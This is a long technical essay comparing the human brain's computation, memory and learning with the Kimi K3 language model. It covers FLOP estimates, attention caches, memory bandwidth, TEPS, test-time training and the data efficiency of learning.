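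Parallel work has a similar effect. In one of Moonshot's examples, more than 20 copies of the model worked simultaneously on an analysis of gravitational waves. Twenty streams at 50 tokens per second take 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is 20 times Carlsmith's low figure for a brain. Some test scores also depend on repeated attempts. Moonshot's results on ZeroBench, a set of hard visual puzzles, allow five tries at each question, so they take about five times as many operations as a single try.

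Estimating from the hardware instead of the tokens leads to the opposite mistake, an overestimate. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on groups of 64 or more AI chips. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a group of 64 can do 6.4 × 10¹⁶, which is near the top of Carlsmith's range. But one conversation at 50 tokens per second uses only about a six-thousandth of that. The group is large partly because it must hold all the weights, and it can serve many users at once from the same copy.

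Carlsmith's figure covers the whole brain, including the parts used for vision, movement and regulating the body. If only a tenth of the brain's arithmetic serves the task, every ratio in the table falls by a factor of ten. For reading, Kimi K3 still uses fewer operations than the brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, by a factor of 19 to 86, but no longer does at 10¹³. For the hour's task, the two use nearly the same number of operations at the central figure.

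Whether to make that deduction depends on the question. A person can't switch off the rest of the brain to read, so the full figure is right for counting all the operations the brain performs while a person does the job. The smaller figure is better for estimating how many operations the job itself takes. Nobody knows what share of the brain's activity serves a given task, so a tenth is only an illustration.

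### The computation between spikes

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) puts the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, at least a thousand times the top of Carlsmith's range. It argues that counting spikes ignores the computation a neuron does between them. Signals arriving at a dendrite spread, fade and interact for many milliseconds. A cortical neuron that stays silent for ten seconds has still combined thousands of incoming signals, and silence may be the correct output.

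Carlsmith's report considers the case where a computer must update every synapse once per millisecond. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, or 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s if each update takes 100 FLOP. The seven-layer network that imitates one rat neuron takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, which gives a higher total of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons.

A synapse that receives no spike adds nothing to the cell's potential, though, so the computer can skip it. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues did this in a 2009 simulation of the cortex, updating each neuron at every time step but each synapse only when a spike arrived. Carlsmith's estimate also includes what neurons do between spikes. The Hodgkin–Huxley model at the top of the range recalculates the membrane's state 10,000 times a second, for a neuron that fires at most about once per second. It leaves out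 the separate activity of the dendrites.

Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy on the report, gave a reason to think that dendrites add little to the operation count. A neuron with 1,000 inputs needs about 1,000 FLOP to add them up and perhaps 10 more to apply a nonlinear function to the sum. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and apply their own function before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only from 1,010 to 1,120 FLOP. Branches merge like those of a tree, so there can't be more of them than there are inputs, and on these numbers the operation count can rise at most about 11-fold.

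As Carlsmith acknowledges, that argument assumes that the computer adds up every input at every step. If it adds up only the spikes, 1,000 inputs at one spike per second deliver about one spike per millisecond, which takes 1 FLOP to add. Recalculating 100 branches every millisecond would take about 1,100 FLOP, a thousand times as much. That is still only 1.1 million FLOP/s per neuron, almost exactly Carlsmith's high-end allowance for firing. The objection is therefore strong against an estimate of 10¹³ FLOP/s but much weaker against one of 10¹⁷.

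Later work on imitating neurons has also weakened the case for 10²¹. Branch-ELM, a network with about 8,000 weights that imitates the same rat neuron, would take about 1.6 × 10⁷ FLOP/s if it used each weight once per millisecond, over a thousand times less than the seven-layer network. Multiplying by 10¹¹ neurons gives 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but most of those neurons are small granule cells, which should be far easier to imitate. The 16 billion neurons of the cortex alone would take 2.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 5 × 10¹⁷ if each has 9,000 synapses instead of the rat neuron's 1,278. Both cortex figures are a few times above Carlsmith's range and hundreds of times below 10²⁰.

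Even these figures are for predicting everything a neuron does, and a task may need much less. We can't tell how much less from the low firing rate, because a neuron could do a lot of useful work before each spike, just as a chess program may calculate for a minute before outputting a single move. Carlsmith wrote that if biological neurons could perform tasks thought to need very large networks, that would be very strong evidence that they do this much work. The TwinProp result is a step toward such evidence, but only for a simulated neuron.

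Kimi K3 provides some evidence that office work doesn't require 10²¹ FLOP/s. If the brain did need that much, the model would be attempting an hour of the same work with about a four-millionth of the arithmetic. It seems more likely that most of the 10²¹ FLOP/s describes details of cells that office work doesn't depend on. This inference depends on how well the model does the work, however, and partly completed office tasks can't show how much arithmetic it takes to do everything a person does.

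## How a person and Kimi K3 use memory while they work

Someone writing a report has to remember a figure from an email, the sentence they are halfway through and why they dropped an earlier plan. Kimi K3 can draw on information stored in three places. Its weights hold what it learned in training and normally stay fixed afterwards. Its attention cache holds a record of the text it is working with until the program clears it. Anything else has to be stored outside the model, in files or notes, and affects the answer only if a program feeds it back in as tokens.

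In an example from the *Kimi K3* model card, a user asks for three random numbers. The model lists five in its hidden reasoning and answers with the first three. When the user asks for the other two, the model can supply them only if the developer's program has sent the hidden reasoning back with the rest of the conversation. Moonshot therefore tells developers to return every earlier message in full.

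### The attention cache, one token at a time

In a full-attention layer, later tokens can't change the key and value of an earlier one, which is why the program can save both. Take "The cat slept because it was tired", counting each word as one token:

1. "The" arrives. The layer saves its key and value, so the cache has one entry.
2. "Cat" arrives. The layer saves a second entry, then compares the query for "cat" with both keys.
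3. "Slept" and "because" add two more entries in the same way.
4. "It" arrives and adds a fifth. The layer scores the query for "it" against all five keys and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. If "cat" scores 2 and the other words 0, the usual formula gives "cat" a share of e²/(e² + 4), or 65%, and each of the others about 9%.
5. The layer averages the five saved values in those proportions, so the result is mostly the value for "cat".

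Without the cache, the program would have to rerun the whole text through the model for every new token. Writing 1,000 tokens would mean processing 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 tokens instead of 1,000. Saved entries never change, so two users who send the same long document can share one copy of its cache, as LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) explains.

### Kimi K3's 24 growing records and 69 fixed ones

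Only 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers keep a record of every token. With ordinary attention, each of a layer's 96 heads would save a key and a value of 128 numbers each, or 24,576 numbers per token. Kimi K3 saves a compressed list instead, from which it can work out the keys and values for all the heads. The configuration on SemiAnalysis's page for *Kimi K3* gives this list 512 + 64 = 576 numbers. At 2 bytes per number,

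cache per token = 24 layers × 576 numbers × 2 bytes = 27,648 bytes

A million tokens therefore take up 27.6 gigabytes.

Each of the other 69 layers has 96 heads, and each head keeps a fixed-size state of 128 × 128 numbers that it overwrites at every token. At 4 bytes per number, the states take up 69 × 96 × 128 × 128 × 4 bytes, or 434 megabytes, however long the text is.

| What the program stores | 1,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
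|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3's cache in 24 layers | 28 MB | 27.6 GB |
| Kimi K3's fixed state in 69 layers | 434 MB | 434 MB |
| Compressed cache, if all 93 layers kept one | 107 MB | 107 GB |
| Uncompressed cache, if all 93 layers kept one | 4.6 GB | 4.6 TB |

Recording one of the 163,840 tokens in Kimi K3's vocabulary takes about 17 bits, so the million tokens of text fit into about 2 megabytes. The cache is about 13,000 times that size because it stores what the layers have computed about each token in its context. It is still much smaller than the weights, which take up roughly 1.5 terabytes.

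The fixed state works like a notebook with no room for new pages. To write to it, a head first fades the old contents, some parts faster than others. It then looks up what the grid currently returns for the new token's key and corrects part of the error. A lookup with the same key afterwards gives

new result = (1 − β) × old result + β × target

where the model computes β, a number between 0 and 1, for each token. If the old result is 1 and the target is 4, β = 1 replaces the old value with 4 and β = 0.5 leaves 2.5. Earlier designs simply added each new value to the old one, which would give 5. SGLang's article on *Kimi K3* describes a text that first puts a man in Beijing and later says he moved to Shanghai. With simple addition, a lookup would return a blend of the two cities.

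Even with the correction rule, a head's grid can keep at most 128 keys completely separate, because a space with 128 dimensions has only 128 perpendicular directions. Any further key overlaps with earlier ones, so a lookup for one fact also returns part of another. If two keys are 60 degrees apart, the result for the first includes half of the second's value.

Chen and colleagues express the limit in bits. An answer can't carry more information about the earlier text than the model's store holds, however well the model represents that text. They add that a model with an exact record of a limited window recalls almost everything inside the window and nothing outside it, while a running summary gradually loses details but keeps the general direction of the text.

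Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, still stores every token but no longer attends to every one. Raschka reports that in each of the 24 layers, a learned selector picks at most 2,048 earlier positions for each new token, or about 0.2% of a million-token text. The selector can still pick the skipped tokens at the next step.

### What a person keeps in mind

Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed experiments that stopped people from rehearsing or grouping items, and put the limit of human working memory at about four chunks. A chunk is a group of items that someone already knows as a unit. The letters "FBI" are one chunk to most Americans and three to someone who has never heard of the agency. Because a chunk can stand for a great deal of stored knowledge, dividing Kimi K3's million tokens by a person's four chunks doesn't give a useful comparison.

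Stored knowledge can help a person recall far more than working memory holds. *Acquisition of a memory skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes a student who practised repeating lists of digits for more than 230 hours and went from 7 digits to 79. He was a keen runner and remembered many groups of digits as race times. When the researchers switched to letters, he managed about six. He had learned to store digits in long-term memory quickly and retrieve them in order, but his working memory hadn't grown.

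The brain needs the hippocampus to form new long-term memories of events. In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing much of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. Molaison could still hold a conversation, keep a number in mind by repeating it and recall much of his earlier life. But once his attention moved on, he lost almost all memory of what had just happened. Similarly, when a program clears Kimi K3's context, the model keeps its old knowledge but loses the conversation. Unlike Kimi K3 with fixed weights, Molaison could still gradually improve at new skills, such as tracing a star while looking in a mirror.

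A brain may need a separate system for fast learning because learning new facts quickly can interfere with what it already knows. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) trained an artificial network on facts about birds and fish, then introduced the penguin, a bird that swims but can't fly. Training on the penguin alone taught the network the new facts quickly but damaged the old ones. Mixing the penguin in with the earlier examples took longer but did far less damage. The researchers proposed that the hippocampus stores an episode at once and later replays it, while the cortex adjusts its synapses in small steps over days, months or years.

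Synapses also change while the brain is using them. A spike leaves extra calcium in the terminal, so for about a second the next spike may release more transmitter. In *Synaptic Theory of Working Memory*, Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks (2008) used a computer model to show that this effect could keep an item in mind without constant firing. Longer-lasting changes can also happen quickly. In mice, Bittner and colleagues (2017) found that a single strong burst of activity in a hippocampal cell could make it start responding to a particular place on a track. The burst strengthened synapses that had been active within a few seconds of it.

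A brain has no clean division between weights and cache, because one synapse can carry both a trace of the last second and the result of years of learning. Kimi K3 stores its weights and cache in different parts of a chip's memory, and one can be deleted without changing the other.

### Exact wording, gist and what remains afterwards

People lose the wording of a text much sooner than its meaning. Sachs (1967) played recorded passages to listeners and then repeated one sentence, sometimes with a change. Immediately after the original sentence, listeners noticed changes in both wording and meaning. After another 80 syllables, or about 27 seconds, they still noticed changes in meaning but did little better than chance when only the wording had changed. People can learn a poem or a speech by heart, but usually only with deliberate repetition.

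Landauer's estimate of 2 bits per second gives a rough idea of how much a person remembers of a longer text. Someone who took 50 hours to read a million tokens would retain about 360,000 bits, or 45 kilobytes, that a later test could detect. That is about a fiftieth of the 2 megabytes the text takes up, and less than 1/600,000 of the size of Kimi K3's cache for the same text.

Kimi K3 can copy out a sentence from the beginning of a long text if the text is still in the cache, but it may not use this exact record well. The model card for *Kimi K3* reports a score of 74.7% on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over very long inputs.

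Some tasks don't require an exact record. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, which can involve a lot of reading. Moonshot ran the test once with the full million-token window and once with a program that condensed the context whenever it reached 300,000 tokens. Kimi K3 scored 90.4% with the full window and 91.2% with the condensed context. A good summary was enough for that kind of search, as it often is for a person, but it would probably not be enough for checking a contract clause by clause.

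Reading text doesn't change Kimi K3's weights, so the model loses what it read when a program clears the cache. A service can prevent this by saving the cache, or it can rebuild the cache by running the same text through the model again. Saving the fixed-size state takes more care, because each token overwrites it and the change can't be reversed. LMSYS's software saves occasional checkpoints and replays the tokens that came after them. A person can't restore an earlier state of mind this way, but can remember roughly what a book was about a week after reading it, without a saved file.

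### How often a weight or a synapse does anything

A stored connection affects the work only when something passes through it. For one stream of text from Kimi K3 at 50 tokens per second, the average is

uses per weight per second = 50 × 104.2 billion / 2.78 trillion ≈ 1.9

The 2% of weights that every token passes through are used 50 times per second. A weight in one of the 896 experts is used 50 × 16/896 = 0.9 times per second, if the router spreads tokens evenly. Hardly any weight is therefore used at the average rate of about 1.9 times per second. On a server that runs 1,000 such streams from one copy of the weights, the average rises to about 1,900 uses per second.

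At the firing rates Carlsmith uses, a synapse carries roughly 0.1 to 1 spike per second, so a single stream of Kimi K3 uses the average weight 2 to 19 times as often as a synapse carries a spike. The brain's total is still higher. Even at 0.1 spikes per second each, its 1.8 × 10¹⁴ synapses carry 1.8 × 10¹³ spikes per second, while the single stream has 5.2 × 10¹² weight uses per second across all its weights.

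### Moving the weights takes longer than using them

A computer chip stores weights in memory and does arithmetic in separate circuits, so it has to move a weight before using it. When the chips serve only one user, they move every active weight for each token the model writes, and use each weight for only 2 FLOP per move.

At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, Kimi K3's 104.2 billion active weights come to 52 gigabytes per token. The real figure is higher, because only the weights in the 896 experts per layer use 4 bits. Attention weights keep 16 bits, and so do the always-on experts, the router and the nearby projections in the setup that *GC-MoE K3* describes. LMSYS puts the attention weights alone at about 72 gigabytes. Counting 16 bits for everything outside the 896 experts gives

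48.6 billion × 0.5 bytes + 55.6 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 135 gigabytes per token

Suppose eight chips share the work, and each can read 8 terabytes and do 10¹⁵ FLOP every second, which is realistic for recent data-centre chips. Reading 135 gigabytes takes them 2.1 milliseconds. The 2.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP for the weights take 0.026 milliseconds, about an eightieth as long. Chips with twice the FLOP/s but the same memory speed would hardly generate text any faster.

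A server gets around this by reading a weight once and using it for many conversations. Each of these chips can do 125 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte. A 16-bit weight requires 1 FLOP per byte for each conversation, so about 125 conversations would keep the arithmetic circuits busy. For a 4-bit expert weight, 31 tokens would be enough, but each expert receives only one token in 56, so the server would need about 1,750 conversations at once.

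Memory is only one of the bottlenecks. At the 113 tokens per second that LMSYS measured for one user, each token takes 8.8 milliseconds, several times longer than the reading alone should take on eight such chips. Much of the remaining time goes to starting hundreds of small computing steps and waiting for chips to exchange results. LMSYS's engineers raised the speed from 44 tokens per second to 113, mainly by merging steps and reducing those waits. Faster communication between chips gave the largest gain, about 28 tokens per second.

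The time it takes to move weights also explains why it helps to have a small draft model propose tokens. For a single user, LMSYS found that checking several proposed tokens together took almost no longer than producing one. On a busy server, the extra tokens compete with other users' work, so the software checks only those likely enough to be right.

Kimi K3 has to read more data from memory when the text is long. With a million tokens in the cache, it reads another 27.6 gigabytes for every token it writes, which adds a fifth to the reading the weights already require. Kimi K3.1 Pro's selector should avoid most of this extra reading, although it has to do some work to choose the 2,048 positions.

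A synapse stores and applies its strength in the same place, so the brain never has to fetch its weights. It still has to send spikes along axons, which takes time and energy.

### Traversed edges per second

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) proposes comparing brains and computers by communication instead of arithmetic. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second, a score from a supercomputer benchmark called Graph500. The computer builds a huge random network of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). It then starts from a randomly chosen node and works outwards until it has reached every node it can, repeats this from other starting nodes, and reports how many edges it followed per second. The arithmetic is trivial, but following the edges is hard because the next one may lead anywhere in the machine's memory, or to another chip across the room.

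Nobody can run Graph500 on a brain, but a brain is already a network, so AI Impacts treats each spike that passes through a synapse as one traversed edge:

brain TEPS = synapses × spikes per neuron per second

*A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) puts each neuron's firing rate at 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. Multiplying that rate by the brain's 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses gives 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ traversed edges per second (TEPS).

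The estimate assumes that busy neurons have no more synapses than quiet ones, and that following an edge conveys about as much as a spike. It also leaves out communication inside neurons, including the interactions in dendrites that make a single cell so hard to imitate. AI Impacts estimates that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with 3,600 to 6,400 links each, counting both incoming and outgoing synapses, while nodes in the benchmark have about 32. It argues that the number of edges matters much more than how they are distributed among nodes, and that the brain's many short connections should make its network easier to follow than a random one.

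In 2014 the best computer on the benchmark reached 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, near the bottom of the brain's range. NVIDIA reports that the run that led the November 2025 list reached 4.1 × 10¹⁴ TEPS, near the top of that range. The run used 8,192 H100 chips on a network with 35 trillion edges, about a ninth to a fifth of the number of synapses in the brain.

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the whole cluster in the NVIDIA run can do about 8 × 10¹⁸, roughly 80 times the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain. But the number of edges the cluster can follow per second is still within the brain's estimated range. It could do about 20,000 FLOP in the time it takes to follow one edge, so communication would probably limit a spike-by-spike simulation of a brain long before arithmetic did.

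A language model needs far fewer jumps around memory. Kimi K3's weights sit in regular grids, which a chip can read in order. The router sends tokens to different experts, but each jump leads to 33 million weights that the chip can use together. TEPS is therefore a good measure of the hardware needed to copy the way the brain works, but a poor guide to the hardware needed to do a person's job in some other way.

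### Models that change during use

Kimi K3 does a limited kind of learning as it reads. When one of its fixed-size grids corrects the value it returns for a key, the correction amounts to one step of gradient descent, the method used in training. The grids hold only 109 million numbers, compared with the model's 2.78 trillion weights, and they reset with each new text. Moonshot had tried the design in 2025 in a smaller model, Kimi Linear. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that it cut memory use there by up to 75% and made output up to six times faster at a million tokens.

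*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) makes the changing part more powerful by replacing the grid with a small neural network that keeps training as the model reads. The network changes more in response to text that it predicted badly, so it remembers surprising material better, and it gradually forgets the rest. The paper reports that the design could find items hidden in texts of more than 2 million tokens.

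*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that instead changes some of its ordinary feed-forward weights by training on text as it reads. The model can look back directly at only the last 8,000 tokens, so older material survives only through its effect on the weights. With 3 billion weights and 128,000 tokens of context, it predicted text as well as a model with full attention and ran 2.7 times as fast, but it was far worse at retrieving an exact item from a long text. It resembles a human reader more than Kimi K3 does, because it retains the gist of a text but not its exact wording.

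Both of these methods start afresh with each text. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues made changes that last. Their model reads a passage, writes study notes and trains on them. When tested without the passage, it answered 47% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it learned more passages, it got worse at questions about the earlier ones, much like the network that learned about penguins.

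A model can also train during use to solve a single hard problem. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about 120 billion weights on its own attempts at one problem, for a few hundred dollars per problem. In one case, the model's code for a graphics chip ran up to twice as fast as the best earlier solution. People also get better at a problem while they work on it, though they usually keep some of the skill for the next one.

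Developers can already make lasting changes to Kimi K3 by training a small set of added weights. In a 12-hour training run, LMSYS raised the model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 43.3% to 76.7%. The engineers chose the problems and decided when to stop, so this is more like sending someone on a course than learning on the job.

These methods narrow the difference in speed, since a model can now change its weights within a single text or task. They do not yet match people's ability to add new knowledge every day for decades while keeping most of the old. A company that serves many users would also need more hardware if each user had a different set of 2.78 trillion weights, because a server is efficient when it reads each weight once for many conversations. Small sets of added weights for each user would avoid most of this extra hardware, and so would written notes,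 which need no change to the model.

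## Many synapses and little text: comparing a lifetime with a training run

By adulthood, a person has heard and read roughly 200 million tokens of language. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, its 2025 model, on 15.5 trillion tokens, about 78,000 times as many. Yet the person's brain has far more synapses than Kimi K2 or Kimi K3 has weights. By the standards of machine learning, the brain is far too large for the amount of text it learns from, and nobody is sure why it learns so well.

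### Words in a lifetime

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), estimates 200 million words by assuming that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, sixteen waking hours a day for 18 years gives 210 million words. Frank (2023) gives a lower bound of 6 million words by age 5 and 30 million by age 20 for someone who hears little speech and doesn't read.

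Even someone who read 250 words a minute for 80 years without sleeping would get through only about 10 billion words, or about a thousandth of Kimi K2's training text.

### The Chinchilla rule

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how to balance model size against the amount of text when training arithmetic is fixed. After training more than 400 models, they found that a model with twice the weights should get twice the text. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per weight. They built Chinchilla to match, training its 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens.

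The brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, in round numbers. By that rule, a model with that many weights should be trained on 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens. A young adult has encountered a ten-millionth of that, or one token for every 500,000 synapses.

The rule gives the best use of a training budget, not the minimum a model needs, and developers often depart from it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts GPT-3 at only one or two tokens per weight and Meta's Llama 3 8B at about 1,900, because a small model with a lot of training is cheaper to run afterwards. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites a finding that the best ratio is lower for higher-quality text. In a mixture-of-experts model, the ratio also depends on whether one counts active or stored weights. Kimi K2 had about 480 tokens per active weight but about 15 per stored weight.

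Larger models learn more from each token, so perhaps the brain's size makes up for its lack of text. The Chinchilla experiments give a formula for testing this:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The loss measures how badly a model predicts text, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to the experiments, including E, the part of the loss that no model can remove. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the 20-to-1 rule follows if α and β are both about 0.35 and B is about 2.85 times A.

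With those values, the two fractions are equal when the budget is split in the best way. An infinite number of weights would make A/N^α zero. The other fraction could then double without raising the loss, which would let D shrink by a factor of 2^(1/0.35), or about 7. Patel puts the factor at about 10, and both estimates are far below 78,000.

The same formula implies that a model of unlimited size trained on 200 million tokens would predict text about as well as a model with 70 million weights trained on 1.4 billion tokens. The second model is smaller than the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Adults understand language far better than GPT-2 did, so the formula does not seem to describe how the brain learns.

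The experiments used at least 5 billion tokens and a standard training recipe, so 200 million is an extrapolation. Loss may also be the wrong measure. The pseudonymous writer Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, points out that even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do, though people are much better at using language.

### What the senses add

Children also see, hear and touch the things that words refer to. Patel estimates that including this sensory information would bring the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. One hundred billion tokens is less than a hundredth of Kimi K2's training text.

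Counting raw bits gives a very different answer. Koch and colleagues (2006) recorded from guinea-pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits per second. Over 18 years of waking life, one eye would send 3.8 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 14 times the number needed to store Kimi K2's training tokens. But most of those bits repeat what the eye sent a moment earlier. Gwern's example is someone sitting in a room staring at a computer screen.

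People born blind or deaf are better evidence than either count. They miss a large share of this sensory data, yet their general intelligence is often normal, so the volume of data can't be what makes people learn quickly. Holding a cup while hearing the word "cup" may still help a child learn, and a blind child can do that too.

### What a genome can pass on

Another explanation is that evolution has done much of the learning before a baby is born. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, which makes 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has at least 1.8 × 10¹⁴ synapses. Even if the whole genome described synapses, it would have at most one bit for every 30,000 of them, so it can't list their strengths.

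It could still contain a short recipe that specifies how fast synapses change, which regions connect to which, and what a baby finds rewarding or painful. Patel compares these to the settings that engineers choose before training and to the loss function, the measure that training is meant to reduce. Good settings can make learning much faster, but the strengths of individual synapses must come mostly from experience and chance.

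What people already know makes a large difference on any new task, wherever that knowledge came from. Dubey and colleagues (2018) disguised the ladders, monsters and other objects in a simple video game. People finished the original game in under 2 minutes, but took over 20 when the main visual cues were hidden. Comparing an adult learning a game with a network that starts from random weights is therefore unfair.

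The gap can disappear when the comparison is fairer. Pandey and colleagues (2023) trained vision transformers on simulated views from the chambers where newborn chicks had grown up. The models learned to recognise an object from new angles, as the chicks had. Trained language models can also learn a new notation from a few examples in their context.

Patel replies that trained models still learn slowly when learning a skill means changing their weights. Developers hire hundreds of experts to produce examples for a single skill, and a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem that a student would practise once or twice. This is a good objection to the idea that evolution alone explains the difference, because a trained model has already had its own head start.

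### Choosing what to learn, idle synapses and other learning rules

Children can ask questions and explore, while a model gets whatever text its developers supply. In theory, a learner who always picked the most informative example could need vastly less data. Gwern doubts that children do this, since they will watch the same video hundreds of times. Gwern also recalls spending weeks as a child making Mario jump into the first pit of a video game to hear the sound effect.

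Developers also select their data. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used filter that keeps 2.4% of a 280-trillion-token collection of web text. Even after such filtering, models train on trillions of tokens. A child's choices, unlike a fixed filter, respond to what the child doesn't yet know, so choice probably explains part of the gap.

Perhaps most synapses are barely trained. At 20 tokens per trained weight, 200 million tokens would be enough for only 10 million weights, or one synapse in 10 million. Counting 100 billion sensory tokens raises that to one in 20,000. The brain does have spare capacity, since some children develop surprisingly well after surgeons remove or disconnect half of it. But barely trained synapses would explain only why the synapse count is so high, not how a person learns so much from so few words.

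The brain may also use a better learning rule. Models learn by backpropagation, which passes the error in the output back through every layer to find how much each weight contributed to it. The brain probably does something else, because its synapses have no obvious way to send such precise signals backwards. Gwern argues that the biologically plausible rules proposed since 1949 have at best matched backpropagation. That is evidence against those proposals, but it is little evidence about the brain's actual rule, which nobody has identified.

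A change of method can greatly reduce the data needed in some settings. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 game-playing program, learns a model of each game and uses it to plan ahead. This saves data but requires extra arithmetic for each move played. After about two hours of play per game, the program beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games, though it did very badly on some games that need long exploration.

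### Gwern's case for excess synapses

Gwern proposes that people generalize well because of their excess of synapses. The idea builds on an effect called grokking. A small network trained on arithmetic problems soon memorizes the answers but fails on problems it hasn't seen. If training continues for long enough, the network sometimes finds the underlying rule and starts to solve the new problems too.

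On this account, current models memorise too much because they have enough text to keep improving by storing facts and shortcuts. Training a much larger network on a small, varied set of texts could push it towards general rules instead. The training would change the network's weights in large steps, which disrupt memorised details. The network's size would matter because having many spare weights creates more smooth routes from one solution to another. Gwern calls the jump to a better solution "catapulting".

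The proposal would explain several odd facts together. People forget most of their early childhood and know far fewer facts than a language model, yet they make fewer baffling mistakes. Children often get worse at something before they master it, as when they are learning to recognise sarcasm. Some people with extraordinary memories struggle with abstraction. Gwern sees all of these as signs of a system that gives up memory in exchange for generality. But a theory designed to fit a list of known facts will fit them, so its predictions matter more:

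- A dense model (one that uses every weight for every token) with perhaps 100 trillion weights, trained on about 100 million words, would seem to stall and then improve suddenly at many skills.
- A small model trained this way would improve faster than usual on the hardest arithmetic problems, even if it did worse on average.
- Small image classifiers would become harder to fool with tiny changes to a picture that people don't notice.

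Gwern began the essay in April 2024, last revised it in June 2026 and labels the proposal "unlikely".

In *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, the software engineer Goedecke thinks the case for overtraining can be made without any claims about brains. Language models make errors that no person of similar ability would make, which suggests that at least one more leap in generalization is possible. Goedecke says it is an open question whether language has rules as deep as those of arithmetic, but thinks it probably does.

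Goedecke also cites two results against the theory. BabyLM, a yearly contest to train models on very little text, has run for four years without producing such a leap, and an experiment with a 9-billion-weight model on limited data didn't produce one either. Gwern could reply that those models were too small. But then almost no affordable experiment on a language model could count against the theory, which makes the arithmetic and image experiments more useful.

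The full experiment would be hard to fund, because it might show no progress for months. The amount of computation is less of an obstacle. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, of which 2 are for running the model and about 4 are for working out how to change the weights. One pass of a 100-trillion-weight model through 100 million words, or 140 million tokens, would take 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. Training Kimi K2 took about as much computation as 35 of these passes.

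### Larger models overfit more to repeated text

A network that learns from a small amount of text must train on it many times. Jha and colleagues tested how this repetition affects models with up to 8.5 billion total weights. They kept the total amount of training text fixed but reduced the share that was new by repeating passages.

Their smallest models used 80 million weights per token and trained on 1.6 billion tokens. A dense model could be trained on the same 200 million tokens, also Patel's figure for a childhood, eight times with little harm. Mixture-of-experts models already did worse after four repeats. They beat dense models when all the text was new but fell behind at 32 repeats, because they had memorised the training text and predicted other text poorly.

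The damage depended on total weights, not active ones. This is evidence against the simplest version of Gwern's idea, since adding weights to a network trained on little text made it generalize worse. Gwern had predicted this result from ordinary training and called for heavy regularization, meaning methods that make memorizing harder. The experiments partly support this approach. With strong dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, mixture-of-experts models beat dense ones even at 64 repeats.

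At extreme repetition, the loss on new text also began to fall again, which looks a little like grokking. But no method matched training on text that was all new, and the largest model was more than 10,000 times smaller than the network Gwern describes. Extra weights don't improve generalization by themselves, and it is still unknown whether they do with the right training.

### Thirty years of arithmetic

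A brain has little text but a great deal of time. Thirty years is nearly 10⁹ seconds, so at Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 30. Kimi K2 used 32 billion weights per token, so its training took about

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The two totals are close, though the brain figure could be a hundred times too high or too low.

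Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3, needed more computation to train. Goedecke assumes 25 trillion training tokens for a model of its size, but only 50 billion active weights. With K3's actual 104 billion, training takes about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At a third of their rated speed, 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips could do that in five or six days.

The leading closed laboratories don't publish their models' weight counts or training token counts, so any estimate for a frontier run is partly guesswork. A model with 10 trillion weights, a tenth of them active, would need 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train on 100 trillion tokens. The table divides the operations in each training run by the operations in 30 years of brain activity.

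| Training run | FLOP | Ratio if the brain is 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 300 | 3 | 0.03 |
| Kimi K3, if 25 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1,600 | 16 | 0.16 |
| Frontier model, guessed inputs | 6 × 10²⁶ | 60,000 | 600 | 6 |

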